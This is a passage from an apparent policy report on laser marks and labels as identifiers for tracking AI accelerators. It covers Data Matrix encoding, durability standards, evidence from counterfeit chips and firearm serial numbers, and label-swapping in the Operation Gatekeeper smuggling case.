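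To fit all this into a small space, manufacturers often use a Data Matrix, a square barcode made of dark and light cells. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Data Matrix bar code symbology specification* (2024), allows light cells on a dark background as well as the reverse, which suits pale laser marks on black epoxy. GS1 (2018), the organisation behind most product barcodes, adds a convention for labelling the contents. The prefix 10 introduces a lot number, 11 a production date and 21 a serial number, and lot and serial numbers can each have up to 20 characters. A chip maker can also use its own format, in which case anyone with a scanner can read the characters but may not know what they mean.

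### A 16 by 16 Data Matrix, worked through

The fourth-smallest square Data Matrix has 16 by 16 cells. Its outer border helps the scanner find the code and work out which way up it is. The left and bottom sides are solid lines, and the other two sides alternate between dark and light. The border encloses 14 × 14 = 196 cells. Each cell represents one bit, and eight bits make a codeword, a number between 0 and 255. The table that GS1 reproduces from the standard gives this size 12 codewords for data and 12 for error correction. Together they take up 24 × 8 = 192 cells, which leaves four over.

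The amount of text that fits depends on the characters. The simplest scheme stores two digits in one codeword by adding 130 to the number they form, so 47 becomes 177. Twelve data codewords therefore hold 24 digits.

Letters need more space, and a scheme called C40 packs them efficiently. It assigns a value to each capital letter and digit, and combines three values into one number:

1600 × C1 + 40 × C2 + C3 + 1

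In ISO/IEC's example, the letters AIM have the values 14, 22 and 26, which combine to give 23,307. Since 23,307 = 91 × 256 + 11, the three letters become the two codewords 91 and 11. In a 16 by 16 code, one codeword switches the scanner to C40, ten more hold 15 characters, and the last holds one character in the simple scheme. The total of 16 characters matches the table. The table predates the standard's 2024 edition, but that edition's list of main changes includes nothing that would alter this size's capacity.

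Sixteen characters are more than enough for a serial number, since seven digits can distinguish ten million chips. GS1's convention uses one codeword to mark the format and another for the prefix 21, which leaves room for a 20-digit serial number.

The code is also small. Tönnies and Müller mention cells 125 micrometres wide or less on the boards inside chip packages. Sixteen cells of 125 micrometres measure 2 millimetres. The standard requires an empty margin one cell wide on every side, so the code needs a square 2.25 millimetres wide, with an area of about 5 square millimetres. The H100's die has about 160 times that area.

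The other 12 codewords protect against damage. A method called Reed–Solomon coding calculates them from the data, so that only a tiny share of possible 24-codeword sequences is valid. When the scanner misreads part of the code, its software can work out which valid sequence was intended if the damage is limited. Correcting a misread codeword uses up two of the 12, roughly speaking, one to find the error and one to repair it. The software can therefore correct up to six wrong codewords out of 24.

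If the software has already located the unreadable codewords, such as those covered by a blob of glue, it needs only one correction codeword to recover each. The table's limit is nine because three of the 12 correction codewords are reserved for detecting errors. Without that reserve, the software might "repair" a badly damaged code into a wrong number.

Whether a scratched code can still be read depends on where the scratches are. The correction can repair six codewords, which can contain up to 48 damaged cells, about a quarter of the area inside the border. But a single wrong cell out of eight makes a codeword wrong, so seven specks of dirt in seven different codewords can defeat the correction, although they cover less than 3% of the code. The border has no such protection, and damage there may prevent the scanner from finding the code.

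Error correction does not protect against forgery. Its rules are public and use no secret key, so anyone can calculate valid correction codewords for any serial number, including a made-up one. A clean scan shows only that the code is well formed and legible.

### From a number to a history

A number becomes useful for tracing when somebody reads it repeatedly and stores the results. In a chip factory, this starts with the wafer. Factories use marks on its outer area that survive polishing and coating, so an optical reader can identify the wafer at each stage, according to Laser Focus World. Each reading can add a database entry with the wafer's number, the production step, the machine, the time and any test results.

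The link between a die and its wafer's number is easy to lose when the factory cuts up the wafer, because the number stays on the wafer's edge. The database has to record where on the wafer each die came from and which package it went into. For an AI chip that combines a processor with several blocks of memory, it has to do this for every block. The package then gets its own mark. Keyence's *Laser Marking Wafers In The Semiconductor Industry*, a sales page for marking equipment, describes a camera that checks whether a new mark is readable and sends the result to the factory's tracking system.

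With such a database, a manufacturer that receives a faulty processor can scan its code, find the wafer it came from, and look for other chips that went through the same machine on the same day. The code on the package could be an arbitrary string, as long as it is unique and has an entry in the database.

For the same reason, someone without access to the database learns little from the number. Intel prints a batch number and a serial number on its processors and asks customers to enter both into an online warranty checker. Customers can read the numbers but can't tell without Intel's records whether Intel issued them. A number missing from the records may be invented, or it may result from a typing error, a misread character or an incomplete database.

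An inspector tracing AI chips would also need records from the manufacturer to match the laser mark on a package with the board serial number in the exporter's paperwork.

Intel now offers certain PC processors with a chain of custody that customers can check digitally (Intel, 2025). Intel says it offers this because buyers of chips for data centres, servers and PCs have trouble confirming where their processors came from, even though Intel has laser-marked its processors for decades.

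## How well do laser marks last in ordinary use?

An inspector can look up a chip's history in a database only if the number on the chip is still readable. The electronics industry often assumes it will be. EPP Europe, a publication for electronics manufacturers, calls laser marks on the metal frames inside chip packages "permanent" without citing any durability test. Armed forces and space agencies have examined durability more carefully because they may keep a part for decades and clean or rebuild it several times.

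### What counts as permanent

*MIL-STD-130N* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for marking military property, requires a mark to be "as permanent as the normal life expectancy of the item" and to withstand the environmental tests and cleaning procedures specified for that item. If a data centre expected to use an accelerator for five years, a mark that faded in the seventh year would meet the standard, but a regulator tracking the chip through resale would want it to last longer.

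MIL-STD-130N has no durability test, and it allows for marks that wear out. If no mark can survive the rebuilding of a part, the workshop may let the old mark be destroyed, as long as it keeps the part linked to its number and re-marks the part before it leaves the workshop. An old military part can therefore have a legitimate new mark.

The standard leaves out most integrated circuits, which have their own specifications. The US Department of Defense's *Resistance to Solvents* (2000) describes a separate test for them. Factories often wash circuit boards after soldering, and the test checks whether the marks on the components survive the cleaning liquids. The tester divides the samples into three groups, one for each liquid, soaks each sample for at least a minute, and brushes the mark ten times with a firm toothbrush, pressing with about the weight of a tennis ball. The tester then repeats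 the soaking and brushing twice. A mark passes if a person can readily identify it from 15 centimetres away in normal room light, using at most a weak magnifier.

The test consists of a few minutes of soaking and thirty strokes of a toothbrush. It is a sensible way to check whether a mark will survive the factory, but it provides little evidence about the mark's condition after years of use. The test also doesn't involve a scanner, and someone looking at a Data Matrix can see that the cells are still there but can't tell whether a machine would decode them.

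The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Semiconductor devices* (2017) includes a similar test in a part called "Permanence of marking". It covers solvents and labels being stuck on and pulled off, but a note in its scope excludes laser-branded packages. The note gives no reason, but presumably it's because a laser mark contains no ink to dissolve or peel away. *Mark Legibility* (2011), from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, includes laser marks but assesses only whether a mark is legible, not how long it stays legible.

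### Grading a code

Machine-readable codes need a stricter test than visual inspection from 15 centimetres. ISO/IEC's *Automatic identification and data capture techniques* (2025) sets out how to light and grade codes marked directly on a part. A verifier, which is a camera with grading software, scores properties such as contrast, cell spacing and the amount of error correction needed. A single bad score gives the whole code a bad grade. The grade describes the code only at the time it is measured, so testing durability requires grading the code before and after exposing it to harsh conditions.

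NASA's *Applying Data Matrix Identification Symbols on Aerospace Parts* (2008) advises users to choose marks that will keep at least a C, on a scale from A to F, while the part is in use. It puts the lowest contrast that a scanner can reliably read at 20%, but asks for 40% at the time of marking because marks fade. In the copper experiment by Lazov, Teirumnieks and colleagues, the slow beam's marks had plenty of contrast to lose, but a scanner might read the fast beam's marks, at about 24%, on the first day and not much later. (The two sources define contrast slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.)

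### Laser marks outside the space station

The most detailed before-and-after experiment took place in orbit. Between 2001 and 2013, astronauts fixed trays of marked samples, mostly aluminium and glass discs 25 millimetres across, to the outside of the International Space Station. The samples spent between one and almost four years exposed to ultraviolet light, atomic oxygen (a very reactive form of the gas) and large swings in temperature. The longest exposure was planned to last one year, but the loss of the shuttle Columbia delayed the retrieval.

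Roxby (2015), in *Marking Tests to Certify Part Identification Processes*, compares the codes' grades before launch and after return. Five codes laser-etched directly into aluminium, on one disc and one plate, had an A before launch and kept it after just over a year. Another code, laser-etched with argon gas present to improve the contrast, kept its A for almost four years.

Marks on added coatings did worse. Two aluminium labels with a silicone coating that a laser can discolour started with an A, but after 16 months one had a D and the verifier could not decode the other. A version with a protective clear coat passed after more than two years. Three laser-markable paints fell from an A to a C or an F, and a label printed with resin-based ink fell from an A to a D. Roxby attributes all these failures to a loss of contrast from ultraviolet light and atomic oxygen.

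How well the laser marks lasted depended on whether the laser had changed the metal itself or a coating on top. Marks in the metal were the most durable in the experiment, while a mark in a coating was the only one that became unreadable.

The experiment is still a weak basis for ranking the marking methods, because it tested only one sample of most of them and the ordinary etched codes spent less time in orbit than the labels that failed. Servers also contain no atomic oxygen and hardly any ultraviolet light, so an ordinary label would probably last much longer there than it did in space.

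Some of the grades changed for reasons unrelated to the marks. A code on acrylic tape improved from a B to an A after its time in orbit, though the mark looked the same up close. Roxby credits better software and lighting. Another code, which a laser had pressed into the metal with shock waves, came back with no visible damage but was too small to decode or grade under the latest verification standards. A chip registry that relied on very small codes would need to make sure inspectors still had scanners that could read them decades later.

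### Compared with ink and labels

NASA's standard also collects results from government tests on the ground, and the entries below are most relevant to electronics. "Engraving" here can be up to 3 millimetres deep, while "etching" only melts the surface, to at most 76 micrometres. Chip marks are roughly 10 to 50 micrometres deep, so they are closer to etching.

| Exposure | Laser etching | Laser engraving | Polymer label | Paper label | Stencilled ink |
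|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrasion | Readable | Readable | Not tested | Unusable | Not tested |
| Lubricating oil | Readable | Readable | Readable | Unusable | Not tested |
| −34 to 60 °C | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable | Not tested |
| Salt spray | Readable | Readable | Readable | Not tested | Not tested |
| Solvent wash | Readable | Readable | Readable | Unusable | Not tested |
| Mechanical cleaning | Not tested | Readable | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable |

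Polymer labels match laser etching for resistance to oil, ordinary temperatures, salt spray and solvents. Their one clear failure in this list is mechanical cleaning, which uses abrasives and is unlikely to be done on a working circuit board. For normal wear inside a server, the case for a laser mark over a good plastic label is therefore weaker than the word "permanent" suggests. The label is also cheaper, though the cost of either is trivial next to the price of an accelerator. Moss, Chakrabarti and Scott (2013), in *Parts Quality Management*, reproduce a survey that put the cost of marking in-house, excluding equipment, at 5 cents for a polyester label and 20 cents for a laser-etched mark.

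There is little evidence on ink. NASA's entry for solvent washing is blank, even though solvents are the main worry with ink on chips. Moss and colleagues note that some industry standards do not consider ink-jet marks permanent. They also found very little testing of laser colouring, which changes a metal's appearance with heat alone. Coloured marks stayed legible after contact with grease, but tests with fuel, oil and other chemicals were incomplete. The good results for etching might not apply to a processor whose metal lid is marked with a thin coloured film.

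The table gives only verdicts, not the number of samples or the grades before and after testing. The results come from tests of aerospace marking, which covered laser marks but not chips. NASA's standard is not to be used for electronic parts, because of concerns about static electricity and damage to components, and it has been inactive for new designs since 2016. IEC's permanence test covers chips, but it does not cover laser marks.

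### Applied to an accelerator

None of these tests used an AI accelerator, so their relevance to one is a matter of inference.

Heat alone probably won't erase a laser mark, because the laser made it by heating the surface far beyond anything a working chip reaches. The aluminium samples on the space station also survived repeated heating and cooling, though bare silicon, black epoxy and nickel-plated copper may respond differently. The adhesive on a board's label seems more likely to fail than an engraved groove. NASA's ordinary temperature range stops at 60 °C, which a processor drawing 700 watts can easily exceed, and its next test, meant for engine parts, is at 1,093 °C. The solvent test for chips heats some metal-lidded packages to 215 °C, but only for a minute. An accelerator's working life falls between these test conditions, with moderate heat that lasts for years and rises and falls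 with the workload.

Thermal paste may hide a laser mark but is unlikely to damage it. Technicians spread the paste between the processor and its cooler to help transfer heat, so it can fill the grooves of a mark on the die or lid. Corbett's complaint that a film of oil could hide a laser mark suggests that paste could do the same until someone wipes it off. Wiping with a solvent is fairly similar to the toothbrush test, so a laser mark should survive it a few times.

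In immersion cooling, the whole server sits in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The closest evidence on how marks would hold up is NASA's finding that laser-etched marks and polymer labels both remained readable after contact with lubricating oil and hydraulic fluid. But the standard's typical chemical resistance test is a one-hour immersion, whereas a server may stay in its tank for years, and the cooling liquid may be chemically quite different. Labels are again the greater worry, because the liquid could weaken their adhesive over that time.

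Repair and resale involve handling and more cleaning. The US Department of Defense's *Method 215, Resistance to Solvents* (2020) covers these conditions better than the chip test does, because it includes printed circuit boards and the liquids used to remove fingerprints and soldering residue.

### A mark that nobody can see

A mark that lasts for years can still be hard for an inspector to read. MIL-STD-130N calls for marks to be readable during normal operation whenever practicable. A mark on an accelerator's package generally would not meet this, because a heat sink or a liquid-cooled metal plate sits on top of the processor. If the server is in an immersion tank, someone would also have to lift it out of the liquid.

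To read the package marks in a data centre with 800 GPUs, eight to a server, technicians would have to shut down 100 servers, remove all 800 coolers and apply fresh thermal paste before refitting each one. Each removal could damage expensive hardware. Inspectors would more plausibly check a small random sample this way and rely on the board's label or the serial number reported by software for the rest. On the H100 modules in most large AI servers, the board's label may be hidden too.

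A mark under a cooler is well protected from light, dust and fingers, so it may be in better condition than the label after several years. It is easiest to reach when the accelerator is already out of the server because it is being repaired, sold or held in a customs warehouse.

The military and aerospace tests simulate wear and accidents, not deliberate tampering. MIL-STD-130N mentions removal only to suggest a warning on labels, such as "DO NOT REMOVE", so that people don't take them off unintentionally.

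## What happens when someone wants the mark gone or changed?

The best evidence on deliberate tampering comes from the trade in counterfeit electronic parts, where people have been putting false marks on ordinary chips for decades and laboratories have been trying to detect them. The US Department of Defense and its contractors use "counterfeit" to mean both imitations and genuine chips salvaged from old equipment and sold as new. A salvaged chip with a false date is a fairly good stand-in for a diverted accelerator with a false serial number, because in both cases the chip is genuine and only the mark is false.

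### Re-marked chips in military aircraft

In 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee asked a group of large defence contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, about suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. They reported about 1,800 cases involving more than a million parts, according to the committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). According to a summary issued with the report, more than 650 companies had supplied the parts. Committee staff traced well over 100 cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% of the suspect parts led to China.

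These figures don't give a rate of counterfeiting, because they leave out how many genuine parts the contractors bought and include only the fakes they noticed. Most of the cases also seem never to have reached the Department of Defense or the police. A reporting system shared by government and industry received only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010.

At a hearing in November 2011, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee described how some of the fakes came to light (*The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense*, 2012). An ice detector for a Navy surveillance plane had failed because a chip fell out of its socket. BAE Systems, which made the detector, examined dozens of chips from the same lot and found that they were used parts that someone had probably re-marked. The markings were inconsistent, many of the metal legs were bent, and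 chips that should have been nearly identical differed in size. BAE had hired a test laboratory to find and screen about 300 of these chips, but the laboratory had screened only the first 50.

In another case, L-3 Display Systems noticed that the failure rate of a memory chip in its cockpit displays had risen from 8.5% to 27%. A tester then found several abnormalities, including a coating over the original surface. By then, L-3 had put chips from the suspect lot into more than 500 displays. The Chinese supplier had chosen 18 samples for testing and sold more than 10,000 of the chips after those passed. The samples may have been genuine or fakes good enough to pass.

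In both cases, people looked closely at the marks only after a part had failed. The behaviour of a diverted H100 with a changed number would give no one a reason to look.

### The GAO's test purchases

A more controlled test came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. As GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes, investigators invented a company, joined two online trading platforms and ordered 16 military-grade parts:

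- seven orders used real part numbers for rare or obsolete parts;
- five used real part numbers but asked for date codes later than the last year of production;
- four used part numbers that had never existed.

Sellers in China filled all 16 orders, including the four for non-existent parts. GAO sent the other 12 purchases to a laboratory, SMT Corporation, which judged all 12 to be "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. GAO reports that the parts had false marks showing the part numbers and logos of authentic products.

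GAO warns against generalising from its result of 12 out of 12. A Senate committee had supplied the part numbers, most of the parts were deliberately chosen to be hard to find, and GAO bought from the first usable seller among the cheapest. Cheap sellers may also do the crudest work.

The individual test results are more useful than the overall verdict. Each purchase contained several pieces, and a purchase failed a test if the laboratory found a problem in the pieces it examined. The laboratory skipped the solvent tests on some purchases because those tests did not suit the part.

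| Test | Signs of a counterfeit | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, mismatched colours, uneven or badly formed marks | 12 of 12 |
| Electron microscopy of the surface | Evidence that someone had removed material | 10 of 12 |
| Opening the package | Wrong or inconsistent dies | 9 of 12 |
| X-ray fluorescence | Wrong metals in the legs | 6 of 12 |
| Solvent test | Marks or coatings that come off | 4 of 6 |
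| Stronger solvent test | Coatings that the first test misses | 3 of 4 |
| X-ray imaging | Dies or internal wiring that differ between pieces | 3 of 12 |
| Package dimensions | Sizes outside the specification | 1 of 12 |
| Soldering | Legs that do not take solder properly | 1 of 12 |

Inspecting the outside worked best. On several purchases, the top of the package was a different colour from the bottom, which suggested someone had resurfaced it. In another purchase, some pieces had faded marks and others had none. Another had deformed logos with too little detail.

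The solvent tests resemble the military durability test with the toothbrush, but here they help expose forgeries. If a chip's real maker uses permanent marks, a mark that washes off is suspicious. In one purchase, the stronger solvent uncovered the remains of an earlier mark with a different manufacturer's name and part number.

Some of the codes were also impossible. Two lots of a memory chip had date codes from 2006 and 2007, but the manufacturer said it had last shipped the part in 2003. The manufacturer of another part said the code on it did not fit the company's marking scheme. This kind of check requires help from the manufacturer but no microscope.

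The dies inside revealed many of the other fakes. When the laboratory opened two pieces from one purchase, it found dies from a competing manufacturer, one with a copyright date of 1986 and the other 1992. Pieces from a single lot normally contain the same version of the die, so a mixture is a warning sign even if every die is the right type.

### When the chip itself is genuine

Three of the purchases, all of the same memory chip, passed die inspection, X-ray imaging and metal analysis. The laboratory still caught all three by eye and with the electron microscope, and each failed one of the solvent tests. In one purchase, the dies matched the authentic part, and someone had apparently changed the date codes to make the pieces look like a single lot.

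These three are the closest match to an accelerator with an altered serial number. Tests of a diverted H100's die, wiring, metals and dimensions would find nothing wrong, so an inspector would have to rely on the surface of the package and the manufacturer's records.

The surface evidence would also be weaker than it was for GAO. GAO had asked for new parts in their original packaging, so scratches or signs of earlier use helped show that the seller was lying. An accelerator that has spent three years in a data centre may have scratches from technicians removing its cooler and wiping off the thermal paste. An inspector would have to distinguish that wear from deliberate removal of the mark.

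Some of the tests are also impractical for expensive hardware. According to GAO's appendix, laboratories usually inspect every piece by eye and with X-rays but use the electron microscope on only two. Opening a package involves cutting it or dissolving part of it, which is a much greater loss for a working accelerator than for a cheap memory chip.

### Standards for the tests

In the defence industry, the standards body SAE International has one standard telling equipment manufacturers how to avoid counterfeits (AS5553), another for distributors (AS6081), and a third covering test methods for laboratories (AS6171). Thomas Sharpe, a vice president of SMT, listed them in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2011, when some were still awaiting release. SAE has kept revising them, and *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park*, a report from the University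 of Maryland research centre CALCE, mentions a course on the 2026 updates to AS6171.

Companies badly needed a common set of test methods. The Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed test reports from its 1,800 cases and found that some companies applied aggressive solvents or opened samples to inspect the die, while others accepted parts after a basic check that they worked.

More recent figures show why a basic check is not enough. ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry, counted 768 parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. Its *2024 Annual Report* gives 1,055 for 2024, including one batch of 248 from the US government. The total fell to 748 in 2025, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. About 69% of those were suspected counterfeits, and the rest failed to meet their specifications without clear signs of fakery. ERAI's categories do not separate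 false marks from other kinds of counterfeiting, so the share of re-marked parts is unknown.

Of the suspected counterfeits reported in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. The rest presumably had no reported electrical result, so about two thirds of those with a known result passed. Akhoundov thinks the true pass rate is probably higher, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports.

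ERAI's totals depend on who chooses to report. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80% of the 2025 reports, and the original chip manufacturers only 4%. A fall in the total could mean that there are fewer fakes, that people report fewer of the fakes they find, or that fakes have become harder to detect.

Worldwide chip sales rose by about 26% in 2025, while reports of suspect parts fell. In the 2025 report, Akhoundov suggests that this may be because much of the growth came from high-end AI components, which are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and subject to regulatory controls. This explanation is plausible for cheaper chips passed off as accelerators, but the complexity of the silicon would not make it any harder to change the number on a genuine accelerator.

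### How skilled were the forgers?

Much of the counterfeiting on the parts GAO bought was poor. Visual inspection alone raised suspicions about every purchase, and the pieces in some orders did not even look alike. But the laboratory's inspectors knew what to look for. The chairman of the Senate inquiry said that a finished counterfeit looks brand new to the naked eye, and the defence contractors who installed such parts had evidently not noticed anything wrong.

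Others at the hearing described more capable counterfeiters. Vivek Kamath, who ran supply chains at the defence company Raytheon, told the committee that exposing a fake could mean going "down to the microns". Sharpe said that since 2009 his company had identified several new re-marking methods that seemed designed to evade the inspections then in use. He believed counterfeiters were watching what laboratories could detect and adapting. Sharpe's company sells authentication testing, so it benefits when customers worry about sophisticated fakes, but Raytheon was a buyer and had no such interest.

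Published cases cannot show how good the best forgers are, because nobody reports a fake that passes every test. The GAO purchases show that ordinary re-marking in 2011 left traces a good laboratory could find. They don't show that all re-marking does, or that a forger with a much larger budget would leave the same ones.

Someone re-marking old memory chips makes little profit on each one, so they have to work cheaply and in bulk, but an accelerator sells for enough to justify hours of careful work on a single package. Evidence from cheap parts may therefore lead us to underestimate what a well-funded smuggler could do.

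### Automated detection

Visual inspection takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried to automate it. *FedEDAuth* (2026) reviews several attempts. One, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Its developers trained it on microscope photographs of authentic chips, so it should reconstruct new photographs of authentic chips well and photographs of counterfeits badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests a counterfeit. AutoDetect was right 83% of the time.

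An accuracy of 83% would be too low for searching a data centre. Suppose inspectors photographed 800 accelerators, eight of which had altered marks, and the software correctly classified 83% of both the genuine and the altered ones. It would catch about seven of the eight, but it would also flag about 135 of the 792 genuine accelerators. Inspectors could use the flags to decide which packages to examine more closely, but not as proof of alteration. They would also need photographs of authentic marks from each model and perhaps each factory.

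Other methods measure physical properties. *FedEDAuth* describes work that used terahertz radiation, which lies between microwaves and infrared light, to distinguish authentic packages from counterfeits by their material. Another method compares circuits that slow down with age to circuits that do not, which can reveal that a supposedly new chip has been used before.

*PDNPulse* (2022) tests a whole circuit board by measuring the electrical response of the wiring that supplies its power. A different chip changes that response. The method separated boards with counterfeit chips from genuine ones without error on one model of development board, but no single threshold could do so on a second model.

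Electrical methods still work when the marks are missing or hidden under a metal shield. But they are limited for tracking because, like opening the package, they can reveal the wrong kind of chip or an old one but not a false serial number on the right kind. Of these methods, only those that examine the surface have much chance of detecting a changed number.

### Serial numbers on guns

Firearms are a useful comparison because police have long used serial numbers to trace them, and criminals have an obvious reason to remove the numbers. Defaced numbers hinder tracing less than one might expect. ATF, the agency that traces guns for US police, reports in *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* that 79.8% of the guns recovered in the United States in 2023 and submitted for tracing were traced to a purchaser.

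ATF lists the most common reasons gun traces failed from 2017 to 2021. Police gave incomplete or invalid information for 7% of guns, dealer records were missing for 5%, and 3% were too old to trace. Partial or obliterated serial numbers come next. The list seems to run from most to least common, so they presumably account for 3% or less.

Police may not submit guns with no readable number, so the true share of defaced guns could be higher. But traces evidently fail far more often because of bad paperwork than because of damaged marks. Good records can also keep a number useful for a long time. In 2022 and 2023, ATF completed 46% of its traces with records from dealers who had gone out of business, which the law requires those dealers to hand over. Any chip registry would also have to preserve records when a reseller or small cloud company closed.

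Laboratories can sometimes recover a number after someone has removed it. Stamping a number into steel compresses the metal underneath, which can stay deformed after the visible number is gone. White and Keller (2015), in *Restoration of firearm serial numbers*, used an electron microscope to detect traces of stamped characters about 760 micrometres below the surface. Recovery is routine enough that OSAC, a US forensic standards group, has drafted a *Test Method for the Restoration of Obliterated Serial Numbers and Other Markings* (2024).

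Laser engraving disturbs a much thinner layer of metal beneath the mark than stamping does, because it does not squeeze the metal. Two experiments tested whether enough of that layer remains to recover the number after the mark is removed, and got nearly opposite results.

*An assessment of a non-destructive magneto-optical imaging technique* compared laser-engraved and stamped characters on steel plates and gun parts. The researchers removed the characters, then tried to recover them with two methods. Both recovered all six stamped characters, and neither recovered any of the 509 laser-engraved ones. The study recommends that gun makers avoid laser engraving for unique identifying marks.

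The United Nations regional centre for disarmament in Latin America and the Caribbean ran the other experiment. Arancibia, Boyce and de Pedro, in *Shedding a Light on Firearms Marking*, report tests on 84 samples with laser marks between 0.12 and 0.23 millimetres deep. Of the 64 metal samples, laboratories recovered the marks on 60, at least in part. All four failures were on aluminium. Three of them were at the shallowest depth, 0.12 millimetres, where laboratories recovered the mark on only one of the four aluminium samples.

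The experiments differed in their metals, their recovery methods and how thoroughly the researchers had removed the marks, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Arancibia and colleagues stress that their sample was small and call for more research. They also cite an estimate that examiners can restore stamped numbers, the easiest kind to restore, in only about one third of real cases, which suggests that real cases are harder than laboratory ones.

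### Could a laboratory recover a chip's number?

Removed marks are probably harder to recover on chips than on guns, because chip marks are shallower. Chip marks are at most about 50 micrometres deep, and the shallowest mark in the UN experiment was more than twice that. US law requires gun serial numbers to be at least 0.003 inches (about 76 micrometres) deep, according to the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence's *Validation and Evaluation of Magneto-Optical Imaging Technology for Recovering Obliterated Serial Numbers*. Most chip packages can't safely take a mark that deep.

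The material is also a problem, because the epoxy in most packages has no metal crystals for a laser to disturb. The UN team's closest test used 20 samples of the plastic in a Glock pistol frame. One recovery method failed completely. The other partly worked in about half of the attempts, but the numbers were visible only briefly before the plastic began to melt. Epoxy behaves differently when heated, so these results may not apply to it. Neither experiment tested bare silicon or nickel-plated copper, the more likely surfaces on a large processor.

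An earlier mark can be recovered from a chip, but a solvent exposed an old part number in only one of GAO's 12 purchases. The forger had covered remnants of that mark without removing them completely. The recovered number told the laboratory the chip's original model, not which individual chip it was.

Gun regulations address this problem more explicitly than the proposals for tracking chips do. An agreement that all UN member states adopted in 2005 says that marks on small arms should be recoverable, as far as technically possible. The Chip Security Act has no equivalent requirement. Some gun makers also repeat the visible mark's information in a hidden mark that is hard to reach after assembly. An electronic identifier could serve the same purpose on an accelerator, because erasing the number on the package would not change the number inside the chip.

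### Removing a mark and replacing it

Removing a mark is the easiest form of tampering. When Sharpe visited the Chinese city of Shantou in 2008, he saw a large network of businesses turning scrap components into counterfeit parts, with little sign that anyone there considered it wrong. Removing marks is a routine step in selling cheap chips, so it probably doesn't require rare skills.

Removing a mark without leaving a trace is harder. All of GAO's purchases showed some visible sign of tampering or reuse, although GAO bought from the cheapest sellers, who were probably not the most careful. Laser marks therefore seem able to meet Ansari's standard of evident tampering under good laboratory conditions. It is less clear that a customs officer with a magnifier and a few minutes could detect the tampering.

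A convincing replacement mark must also contain the right information. When GAO requested chips with impossible date codes, sellers supplied them, and the manufacturers' records showed that the codes were false. Inspectors could check an accelerator's serial number in a similar way if they had access to NVIDIA's records. An invented number would probably not appear there, so the forger would need the real number of another H100, which would make the re-marked chip a copy as well.

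How much someone needs to alter the mark depends on who will see the chip. A counterfeiter wants a part to look newer, faster or more robust than it is, and the customer has good reason to inspect it. A smuggler's customer may know where the accelerator came from and care only that it works. If so, they have no reason to reject a package with a blank or badly scratched surface. The smuggler may only need to make the chip anonymous, which takes far less skill than making it look like a different chip.

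A chip without a readable mark still carries some risk for its holder. If every legal H100 had a readable mark, an inspector who found one without it would have good grounds to ask questions, and perhaps to seize the chip if the law allowed. But the inspector might still be unable to trace the chip to its first buyer, unless the board's label or the electronic identifier made that possible.

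## What happened to serial numbers in the AI chip smuggling cases?

In the public AI chip smuggling cases, the tampering has involved labels and paperwork, and nobody is known to have removed or altered a laser mark on an accelerator. The cases are still the best evidence of how people treat identifiers on hardware worth millions of dollars. US prosecutors say conspirators replaced or moved labels in Operation Gatekeeper and the Super Micro case. In a case involving the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, serial numbers led back to the original sale. Much of this is still allegation, and only two men and one company are reported to have pleaded guilty so far.

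### Operation Gatekeeper and the SANDKYAN labels

The US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors between October 2024 and May 2025.

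The Wire China traced the purchases through court documents. Hsu bought the processors from Lenovo, telling its compliance staff that his first order was for a user in the United States. That order cost $10.8 million and was for 60 baseboards, each with room for up to eight processors. In November 2024 a courier flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone had altered the labels, so the boards apparently travelled with their genuine serial numbers. This didn't prevent the shipment, presumably because nobody on the route had a reason to compare the numbers with a sales record.

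Federal agents intercepted part of a second order in Atlanta in February 2025, and Hsu switched to a network of warehouses around New York City. Prosecutors say that Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, hired people to disguise NVIDIA hardware in these warehouses by relabelling it before export.

The main public account of the relabelling is the affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* by O'Neill (2025), an agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security. It quotes from a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025, a member posted a photograph of a false label next to a measuring tape. Another said they needed two labels "to cover these two parts: the barcode and NVIDIA trademark". That evening someone reported finishing all 60 units, which O'Neill takes to mean baseboards. If they cost about as much as Hsu's first 60, the crew had disguised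 roughly $11 million of hardware in a day. The Chip Security Act would have the government estimate the cost of defeating its mechanisms at scale. For adhesive labels, these messages suggest that the cost is about a day's wages for a few people.

An undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May and watched two workers replace NVIDIA labels with ones branded SANDKYAN. One worker said they were doing it for "export purposes". Agents searched for a company called SANDKYAN and found none. When they returned the next day, the outer boxes also had new labels, with the description "Adapter Group" and new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. Someone had put fresh tape over the tamper-evident tape.

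The disguise therefore covered the boards as well as their boxes. One photograph from the chat shows eight SANDKYAN labels on a single baseboard, so some of the hidden codes were probably on the individual processor modules. O'Neill mentions labels, barcodes and a trademark, but no laser mark. The disguise was done entirely with stickers and, in the terms used for forging a chip's identity, was partly removal and partly re-marking.

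Agents uncovered the scheme through a tip, received on 10 May, about pallets of processors bound for China. They reached the goods before they left the country. The Wire China could not establish who had supplied the tip. Erich Grunewald, who had recommended a chip registry two years earlier, told The Wire China that somebody had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart".

### What the false labels hid and what they gave away

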